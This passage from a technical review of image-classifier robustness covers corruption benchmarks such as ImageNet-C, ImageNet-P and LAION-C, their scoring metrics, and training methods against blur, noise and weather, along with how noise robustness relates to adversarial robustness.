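People could still easily recognise the images at a noise level of 90. Dodge and Karam suggested that blur did so much damage because the networks relied on texture, which blur removes. Blur barely changed the output of VGG-16's first layer but greatly changed that of its last convolutional layer. Liao and colleagues' pixel-trained denoiser left errors that grew through the layers in a similar way.

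*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) tested whether people also find distorted images hard to recognise. Fifteen people recruited online sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds, with example pictures available throughout. Dodge and Karam discarded the results of one person who scored 8% on clean images. The others averaged 92.9%.

People and networks first saw the most distorted version of each image. If they named the breed correctly, every milder version also counted as correct. If not, they tried the next milder version. The networks did about as well as people on clean images but much worse on distorted ones, even after fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) on the same kind of distortion. People did better with noise than with blur, while the networks did better with blur than with noise.

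This procedure may have favoured people slightly. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds has a 10% chance of being right on the first attempt, but a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. A network that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing from the extra attempts, and under heavy distortion the networks without fine-tuning assigned most images to one or two breeds. The extra attempts could not have affected people's results at the strongest distortion, because everyone saw it first.

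### How ImageNet-C works

Each of these studies used its own distortions, so their results were hard to compare. In July 2018, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C, a common test with 15 corruptions. The 2019 revision kept these corruptions but replaced a second dataset, made of icons, with ImageNet-P.

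| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 test conditions. Applied to all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, they produce 3.75 million images.

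A program generates every corruption. For Gaussian noise, it adds a random number from a normal distribution to each colour value. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, which makes dark scenes look grainier. A pixel that should receive 100 photons typically varies by about 10, or a tenth of its value, while one that should receive 4 varies by about 2, or half. For pixelation, the program enlarges a low-resolution copy of the image.

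Fog uses the diamond-square algorithm, which makes random cloud-like patterns:

1. Give the four corners of a square random values.
2. Set the centre to the average of the corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the middle of each side in a similar way, from the points around it.
4. Repeat within the four smaller squares, using smaller offsets.

The benchmark adds a different cloud to each image. It stores the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the Gaussian noise test includes a little compression.

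In the 2018 version of their benchmark paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich said that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 test conditions. In the revision, they discourage such training and ask researchers to declare it. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network copes with corruptions it has not seen, and Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2017 that the benefits of training on particular distortions did not carry over to others. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

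Hendrycks and Dietterich also released versions with smaller images, including CIFAR-10-C. They had warned in their 2018 paper that results on 32 × 32 pixel images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, so CIFAR-10-C is a poor substitute for ImageNet-C.

### Mean corruption error

Write E(s, c) for the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The network's corruption error is

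CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Suppose a network's errors for one corruption at the five severities are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The sums are 250 and 395, so the corruption error is 250/395 = 63.3%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

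Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how hard each corruption is. AlexNet's average error ranged from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. However, the division also makes mCE easy to mistake for the percentage of images misclassified. A 50-layer ResNet has an mCE of 76.7%, but the published figures imply that it misclassified about 61% of the corrupted images, compared with 79% for AlexNet.

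mCE does not weight corruptions by how common they are, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness does. Frosted glass counts as much as a change in brightness, and the most severe fog counts as much as the mildest. A user with a particular camera and climate would do better to look at the separate scores for each corruption.

A network can get a good mCE just by being accurate on clean images. Relative mCE therefore measures how much the error rises. For each corruption, it takes

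relative CE(c) = Σₛ [ E(s, c) − E_clean ] / Σₛ [ E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean ]

and averages the 15 results. The printed formula lacks the brackets, but the published scores match this version. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. If the network in the example has a clean error of 20%, its errors rise by a total of 150 points and AlexNet's by 177.5, so the relative corruption error is 84.5%. The network looks much less impressive than it did at 63.3%.

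### Results from AlexNet to ResNeXt

All the networks in this table trained only on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
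| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Gaussian noise, for example, raised AlexNet's error by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%, and ResNet-50's by 47, from 23.9% to about 71%. ResNet-50 was more accurate on noisy images only because its error on clean images was lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs and that so-called superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman", although they did not test people on ImageNet-C.

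Relative mCE can penalise accurate networks, however. AlexNet's error can rise by at most 56.5 points before reaching 100%, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. If a corruption made both networks fail on every image, ResNet-50's corruption error would be 100% but its relative corruption error would be 135%. The score is also unstable when AlexNet loses little accuracy. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet's relative corruption error for JPEG compression was 229%.

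The DenseNet and ResNeXt results are better evidence of progress because these networks improved on both scores. ResNeXt-50 had almost the same clean error as ResNet-50, but its mCE was 8.5 points lower. Within each family, the larger network was more robust. Some training methods also lower mCE.

### ImageNet-P and flickering predictions

A classifier applied to video should not change its answer whenever the camera moves slightly. ImageNet-P tests this with sequences of more than 30 frames, each sequence made from one ImageNet photograph. In one kind of sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The ten kinds are two of noise, two of blur, and one each of snow, brightness, sliding, rotation, tilt and change of scale.

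For most of them, the flip probability is

FP = the share of neighbouring frames with f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)

If a network labels the first 10 of 31 frames "cat", the next 5 "dog" and the rest "cat", its answer changes twice in 30 comparisons between consecutive frames, so its flip probability is 6.7%. The frames in a noise sequence have no natural order, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean image instead. The flip rate is the network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average flip rate over the ten kinds of perturbation.

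On the scale sequences, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, compared with 23.5% for AlexNet. The flip rate is measured relative to AlexNet, so ResNet-18's was 66%. The mean flip rate was 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101.

The flip rate does not measure accuracy, so a classifier that gives every image the same label scores a perfect 0%. It can also rank classifiers differently from mCE. VGG-19 had a better mean flip rate than ResNet-18, 66.9% against 72.8%, but a worse mCE. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 slightly improved its flip rate but worsened its score on Hendrycks and Dietterich's other measure of stability, which tracks changes in the order of the top five labels.

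### Rain and fog for self-driving cars

A driving system's error in bad weather can cause a crash. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Each network takes camera images of the road and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees either way.

Nobody had recorded the right angle for the altered images, so Tian and colleagues assumed that rain or fog should not change it much. They reported an error whenever

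(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² > λ · MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. Angles are on a scale from −1 to 1. By the paper's figures, one of the networks, Rambo, had an MSE of 0.05. With λ = 5, the allowed squared error is therefore 0.25, which corresponds to 12.5 degrees.

At this setting, the three networks made 4,448 errors in fog and 741 in rain. The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but its tables consistently give them in this order. Rambo made 4,112 of the fog errors, while another network, Chauffeur, made 650 of the rain errors. The counts depend heavily on the threshold λ. Rain errors fell from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by eye and judged 34 of the fog cases and 23 of the rain cases to be false alarms.

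Mean squared error does not depend on the choice of λ. For Epoch, the third network, it rose from 0.10 on the original images to 0.13 in rain and 0.18 in fog.

Temel and colleagues introduced CURE-TSR, a test on traffic signs, in 2017. Hendrycks and Dietterich list it among the earlier datasets of corrupted images.

### Whether simulated weather predicts real weather

Tian and colleagues made their rain and fog with Adobe Photoshop filters. They conceded that their images might not match reality exactly, because real scenes depend on factors such as the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops. *DeepRoad* (2018) criticises the results as unrealistic and describes the rain as a group of lines drawn over the picture. It instead uses a generative adversarial network to create driving scenes in heavy snow and hard rain.

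Fog has a more specific problem. In real fog, the light from an object fades with its distance d, and the camera sees roughly

t · (object's colour) + (1 − t) · (fog's colour), with t = e^(−βd)

where β measures how thick the fog is. If β is 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. An ordinary photograph does not record distances, so a cloud pattern laid over it may hide the nearest car and leave the farthest one clear. A steering network could fail on such an image for reasons that would never arise on a foggy road, or pass and then fail on the road.

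An important advantage of simulation is that the scene stays the same. If a network steers differently once fog is added, the fog must be the cause. With photographs taken on clear and foggy days, the change could also come from differences in traffic, light or place.

Making simulated fog look more realistic would not establish whether results on it carry over to real fog. The useful test is to run several networks on both and see whether the same ones do well on each. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Hendrycks and Dietterich made this comparison. Their results are good evidence that networks are sensitive to fog-like changes, but much weaker evidence of how often a network would fail in real fog.

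### ImageNet-C after web-scale training

ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on corruptions they have not seen before. It was reasonable to assume this of networks trained only on ImageNet, but many later networks were trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that good ImageNet-C scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions instead of an ability to handle new ones.

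Scores on ImageNet-C have risen. ResNet-50 classified about 39% of the images correctly, judging by the 2019 figures, while Li and colleagues compared 40 networks that each classified at least 60% correctly. The large networks they plotted lost only a little accuracy as the corruptions became more severe.

The researchers who built the LAION-C benchmark searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. They also measured how far each benchmark was from LAION using FID, which compares two sets of images by a network's internal features. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

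LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, each at five strengths. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing scores about 6%. Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The best network differs from row to row.

| Distortion | Best person | Best network | ResNet-50 |
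|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Covered with image patches | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |

The best single network, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the general-purpose models of 2026 would do.

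The last two rows of the table may be unreliable, because the paper's tables disagree on these distortions for another network. On geometric shapes, one table lists 64.4% for that network, while the results by strength in another average about 12%. For image patches, the figures are 24.6% and about 45%.

Li and colleagues also cite LAION-C's difficulty as evidence that its distortions are new to the networks. This is a weaker argument than the image search, because they tuned the strongest level until either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than guess. An image can be hard because it is unfamiliar or because little of the object remains. At the strongest level, the image patches cover about 92% of the object. Fine-tuning on the distortions raised one network's accuracy on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so enough information remained under that distortion.

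None of this measures how much of the improvement on ImageNet-C comes from familiarity with the corruptions. A direct test would train the same network twice, once on ordinary web images and once after removing the blurred and noisy ones. ImageNet-C also still ranks networks in much the same order as LAION-C. The rank correlation across the 40 networks was 0.66, which means that the two benchmarks rank a pair of networks in the same order about five times in six.

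Networks can now reach high accuracy without seeing as people do. Dodge and Karam found little correlation between the errors of people and networks in 2017, and Li and colleagues later found only limited agreement, at most about 0.45 on a scale where 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images. They suspect that some networks identify heavily covered objects from the visible background. This works in a benchmark built from ordinary photographs but would fail when an object appears somewhere unusual.

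## Training networks to withstand blur, noise and weather

The most direct way to make a classifier better at recognising blurred or noisy images is to train it on such images. This works well when the test images have the same distortion as the training images. It is harder to train a network that also handles distortions absent from its training images and stays accurate on clean images.

### Fine-tuning on blurred images

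In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG-16 network already trained to classify sharp ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on different mixtures of sharp and blurred images for three passes through the training set. They blurred images by spreading each point over a disk to imitate an out-of-focus lens, along a straight line to imitate a moving object, or along a random curved path to imitate camera shake.

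The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's first five choices.

| Fine-tuned on | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp, defocus of radius 4 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 66.9% | 73.2% | 81.1% |
| Sharp, defocus of radius 2 to 8 | 90.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
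| Defocus of radius 8 only | 16.1% | 67.0% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
| Sharp, camera shake | 90.6% | 87.8% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning on sharp images and a range of defocus blur recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on sharp images by only 0.3 points. The sharp images were essential, since the network trained only on heavy blur could hardly recognise sharp photographs. The drop was larger in some other settings. When the network received images at twice the size, for example, fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on sharp images from 90.8% to 87.9%.

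Robustness to one kind of blur carried over only partly to others. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly reduced accuracy on horizontal motion. Defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while motion removes it in only one. Training on camera shake helped with every kind of blur in the table, probably because its 10,000 random paths covered a much wider range of shapes and directions.

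Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried removing the blur before classification. Even with the exact blur given, deblurring took about four minutes per image, and the original network then scored 87.0% on a sample of images with radius-8 defocus. The network fine-tuned on a range of defocus blur scored 87.2% on the same images without deblurring or any information about the blur's strength.

### A separate expert for each distortion

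In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2017), a network fine-tuned on noise did poorly on blur, and one fine-tuned on blur did poorly on noise. Dodge and Karam therefore combined several specialised networks, a design known as a mixture of experts:

1. Three VGG-16 networks classify the image. One trained on clean images only, one on clean and noisy images, and one on clean and blurred images.
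2. A small gating network looks at the same image and produces three weights that add up to 1.
3. The system multiplies each expert's class probabilities by its weight and adds the results.

In symbols, the output is

p(x) = w₁(x) · p_clean(x) + w₂(x) · p_noise(x) + w₃(x) · p_blur(x)

Suppose the three experts assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 to the label "boat" for a noisy picture of a boat. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.77, compared with 0.47 for a plain average.

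To train the gating network, Dodge and Karam first found the best weights for each type and strength of distortion on a set of validation images. The gating network then learned to predict these weights from an image alone. The best weights were nearly equal for mild distortions, while for strong ones the matching expert had the largest weight.

The next table gives results on 50 ImageNet classes. Each figure is the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion strength, scaled so that 1 means perfect accuracy at every strength.

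| Classifier | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean expert | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Noise expert | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Blur expert | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| One network trained on both distortions | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Plain average of the three experts | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Experts with gating | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The gated experts did only slightly better than one network trained on both distortions, but needed three times as many parameters. When the experts kept separate convolutional layers but shared the large layers after them, the number of parameters fell from 405 million to 164 million, and the score rose on all three datasets tested. Sharing the early layers instead worked much worse with a similar number of parameters. Adapting to noise and blur therefore seems to depend mainly on the convolutional layers.

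In an example from Vasiljevic and colleagues' fine-tuned network, the sharp and blurred versions of an image still produced different features in the early layers, but similar ones by the last convolutional layers.

A mixture of experts still requires the designer to know which distortions to expect. Dodge and Karam tested theirs only on noise and blur, so their results don't show how it would perform on fog, for which it has no expert.

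### Correcting the most sensitive filters

Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, looked for a smaller repair. A convolutional layer contains many filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern, and they suspected that distortion affects some filters much more than others. To measure this, they ran a network on distorted images, replaced one filter's output with its output for the clean image, and checked how much the accuracy improved:

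correction priority = accuracy with that filter's output replaced − accuracy without the replacement

In AlexNet, replacing the outputs of the worst-affected half of the filters in one layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. The filters most sensitive to blur were mainly edge detectors, while those most sensitive to noise also included filters that respond to patches of colour.

When DeepCorrect classifies a distorted image, no clean version is available, so it has to estimate what the network's filters would have output for the clean image. The outputs of the filters most sensitive to distortion pass through a correction unit, a small stack of convolutional layers with a shortcut connection around it. The corrected outputs then rejoin those of the other filters and continue to the next layer. Borkar and Karam trained only these units, on clean and distorted images, and left the original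 network's weights unchanged.

AlexNet's accuracy, averaged over clean images and six strengths of Gaussian blur, was 23.1%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 46.0%, while adding correction units instead raised it to 50.7%. For noise, the figures were 23.8%, 48.9% and 50.9%. The units had 2.8 million weights to train, compared with 61 million for the whole network. They more than tripled the computation per image, but a compressed version needed only slightly more computation than the original AlexNet and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy.

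Correction units attached to the most sensitive half of a layer's filters did better than units attached to the least sensitive three quarters, so the extra weights alone do not explain the improvement. The comparison with fine-tuning is less certain, because the correction units started with a learning rate a hundred times higher, and a different schedule might have helped the fine-tuned network.

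BM3D, an ordinary denoising program, did almost as well on noise. When it processed the images before the unmodified AlexNet classified them, accuracy was 50.3%, although BM3D must be given the noise level in advance. A deblurring program used in the same way gave 21.9% accuracy on blurred images, lower than AlexNet alone.

### Feature quantisation

DeepCorrect learns what a given distortion does to a network's features. In *Feature Quantization for Defending Against Distortion of Images*, Sun, Ozay and colleagues (2018) instead tried to make the features less sensitive to distortion in general. They argued that distortion changes the shape of the feature distribution in ways that ordinary normalisation cannot undo, since it typically corrects only the average and the spread.

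Their remedy is an extra function between each convolutional filter and the ReLU that follows it. Borkar and Karam describe three versions of this method. The first uses a floor function with an adaptive step size, which rounds values down to the nearest step. The other two raise values to a power, one with an exponent learned in training and the other with an exponent that depends on the data.

With a step of 0.5, for example, the floor function turns both 1.30 and 1.42 into 1.0, so a small change caused by noise disappears. But if noise moves a feature from 1.48 to 1.52, the output jumps from 1.0 to 1.5. A power function has no such jumps. With an exponent of one half, it turns 4 and 9 into 2 and 3, which brings large values closer together.

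Borkar and Karam write that networks with these functions did worse than the original network on some distortions, including defocus blur and added noise, and were much less accurate on clean images. No version was consistently the best. Borkar and Karam were promoting a competing method, but these are serious drawbacks for a defence meant to work on any distortion.

### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, also wanted a remedy that did not depend on a list of distortions. They were mainly concerned with small changes from compression, resizing and cropping, which can give two nearly identical images very different outputs. For each training image x, they made a copy x′ with random Gaussian noise and minimised

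J(x, y) + α · D( f(x), f(x′) )

J is the usual classification loss, f(x) is the network's output, D measures the difference between two outputs, and α sets the weight of the second term. For classification they used

D = −Σⱼ pⱼ(x) · log pⱼ(x′)

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. They call this the KL divergence, but the formula is actually the cross-entropy, which is not zero when the two predictions agree. If both are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", D is 0.50. If the noisy copy's prediction changes to 0.6 and 0.4, D rises to 0.59. The term therefore rewards stable predictions and, to some extent, confident ones.

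Plain data augmentation would add J(x′, y), which trains the network to give the noisy copy its correct label. Stability training requires only that the noisy copy get the same output as the clean one. Zheng and colleagues chose this because augmentation with noise had damaged a network for ranking similar images. Its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 5,065 with 0.2, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial logit pairing later used the same idea with adversarial copies instead of noisy ones.

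Stability training improved the detection of near-duplicate images after compression, resizing and cropping. Its value against stronger distortions is disputed. Dodge and Karam pointed out that networks are already fairly robust to JPEG compression. When Borkar and Karam applied stability training to AlexNet, accuracy fell slightly on both blur and noise. On an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 34.5% on noise but fell on all four kinds of blur they tested.

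Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, judged stability training more favourably than Borkar and Karam had. In their ImageNet experiments, it matched or beat data augmentation on particular distortions and gave better robustness to strengths and types not seen in training. It was also less sensitive to the choice of settings. Borkar and Karam had tried only one setting, taken from the original paper, with α at only 0.01, so their poor results may be due more to that setting than to the method.

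In 2023, data augmentation and matching features between paired images were still common ways to make networks robust to corruption, according to Yang, Dong and colleagues in *Vector Quantization With Self-Attention for Quality-Independent Representation Learning*.

### People, networks and unfamiliar noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reported the most thorough early test of whether robustness carries over to new distortions. It first compared how well people and three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) sorted images into 16 broad classes, as in LAION-C. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments, which totalled 82,880 trials.

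| Distortions | Result |
|---|---|
| Greyscale, opponent colours | People and networks about equal |
| Low contrast, equalised power spectrum, phase noise | People slightly better |
| Uniform noise, low-pass filter (blur), high-pass filter, rotation, three "eidolon" distortions | People clearly better |

Opponent colours replace each colour with its opposite. The power spectrum describes how much of an image consists of coarse and fine patterns, and phase noise shifts the positions of those patterns. Eidolon distortions scramble an image's local structure.

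The networks also made different kinds of errors from people. As images got harder, people kept using all 16 answers about equally often, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152 classified almost every image with strong uniform noise as a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained 50-layer ResNets from scratch on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion far outperformed people on it, so neither the network's design nor a lack of information in the images had been preventing good performance. The training sometimes improved performance on other distortions a little and sometimes worsened it.

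The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one did little better than chance on the other, although the two look much alike to people. The researchers did not measure people's accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested it would be similar to that on uniform noise.

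Training on a wider variety of distortions did not make networks robust to a new kind of noise. Two networks were each trained on every distortion in the experiment except one kind of noise. They did well on all eight distortions they had seen, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions may not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible one. Their evidence is strong for the kinds of noise they tested, but it does not show that robustness never carries over to other distortions. They trained their networks on only about a fifth of ImageNet, and Vasiljevic and colleagues had found that training on camera-shake blur helped with other kinds of blur.

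Training on stylised images gives better evidence that augmentation can help with unfamiliar corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues later used style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, to discourage networks from relying on texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised images had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 69.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7% for one trained only on ordinary images. Style transfer is not one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, so the improvement did not come from training on the test corruptions.

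### Preprocessing, network design and size

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried to improve robustness without training on corrupted images. One method was a form of histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values within each part of an image. In a foggy area where all the values lie between 150 and 180, for example, it widens the range and makes outlines clearer. A limit on the stretching keeps it from amplifying noise too much. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 for five passes over images processed this way lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 74.5% and slightly reduced its error on clean images. Their attempt to remove corruptions with a denoiser failed.

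Multiscale networks gave a somewhat larger improvement. An ordinary convolutional network starts with fine detail and gradually combines it into a view of the whole image. A multiscale network processes coarse and fine versions of the image side by side, so the coarse view can help it ignore noise in individual pixels. Two designs, MSDNet and Multigrid, had mCEs of 73.6% and 73.3%, although their clean error was 0.7 points higher than ResNet-50's. Neither made predictions noticeably more stable on ImageNet-P, the benchmark of slightly changing frames.

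Designs that combine more features at each stage did better on both benchmarks. DenseNet passes the outputs of earlier layers directly to later ones, and ResNeXt adds the outputs of many parallel branches. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50 lowered mCE slightly more than training on stylised images did. The larger versions of both designs had lower mCEs and made steadier predictions. The mean flip rate fell from 56.4% to 46.9% between the smaller and larger DenseNets, and from 52.4% to 43.2% between the two ResNeXts. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that greater capacity and redundancy help large networks stay stable when part of the input is corrupted.

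Later networks trained on huge collections of web images score higher still on ImageNet-C. They also tend to be larger and have newer designs, so it is unclear from their scores alone how much of the improvement comes from the data and how much from the network.

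## How robustness to attacks and to corruptions is related

Researchers mostly tested adversarial defences only against attacks, and training for blur and noise only against blur and noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich found some evidence that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions overlap. They tested a public ResNet-50 fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that longer PGD attacks had already broken, on a small-image version of ImageNet-P. Its predictions flipped between frames 41% less often than without the fine-tuning, and its top five labels changed order 40% less. The improvement covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

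Some of this improvement is to be expected, because logit pairing directly trains the network to keep its class scores steady. A network with steady outputs can also still be wrong. Even so, a defence can evidently remain useful after attackers have beaten it.

### From errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions are more closely connected. If a network makes even occasional errors on noisy images, they said, one should expect adversarial examples about as close to the original images as those attackers find.

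Suppose a flat boundary, as in the proof for randomised smoothing, separates right answers from wrong ones at a distance d from a clean image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the smoothing formula gives, with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution,

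d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A change to the photograph in the right direction therefore always causes an error, even though it is about 167 times shorter than noise that causes one only 1% of the time. Spread evenly, that change moves each value by less than a sixth of a brightness level.

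Moving the boundary a little further away, to a distance of 0.5, would require the error rate at this noise level to fall from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

The calculation assumes that the boundary is flat and that noise never changes an image's correct label. It also applies to one image at a time. An average error rate of 1% could come from a few images that fail in nearly every noisy copy while the rest are safe. Ford and colleagues checked for this in a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1, and found that about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand.

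The formula assumes a flat boundary, which deep networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the line the formula predicted. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with boundaries further away than the formula predicted from its errors in noise.

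Individual pictures can fit the flat-boundary prediction much less well. With noise at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found a "poodle" at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri" only 0.024 away. If the boundary there were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri", so unless it really made that many such errors, that boundary is strongly curved.

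A second argument, which makes no assumption about the boundary's shape, uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, this distance is again 0.23. However, the inequality doesn't limit how far the clean image is from an error. For example, a classifier could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies would fall outside that distance, and most of the others would be within 0.2 of an error, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest one. The claim about clean images therefore depends on the experiments.

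### Noise as a check on defences

If robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions are related, a defence that really moves the decision boundary farther from the images should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested this on ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had broken, including JPEG compression, total variation minimisation, pixel deflection, the guided denoiser, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test takes little work because it doesn't require designing or tuning an attack.

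Testing a defence under noise can also give the wrong answer about its robustness to attacks. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstands L∞ attacks, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under noise that affected each pixel with probability 0.2, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The network's threshold filters make its decision boundary far from flat. Conversely, logit pairing made predictions steadier under noise but did not stop strong attacks. A poor result under noise is a good reason to attack a defence harder, but it does not refute the defence's claimed robustness to attacks.

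### Better on noise, worse on fog

Adversarial training does not help with every corruption. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to compare four ways of training a wide residual network in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). One of the four used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those. The figures are accuracies, except in the last row.

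| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Frosted glass | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
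| mCE | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

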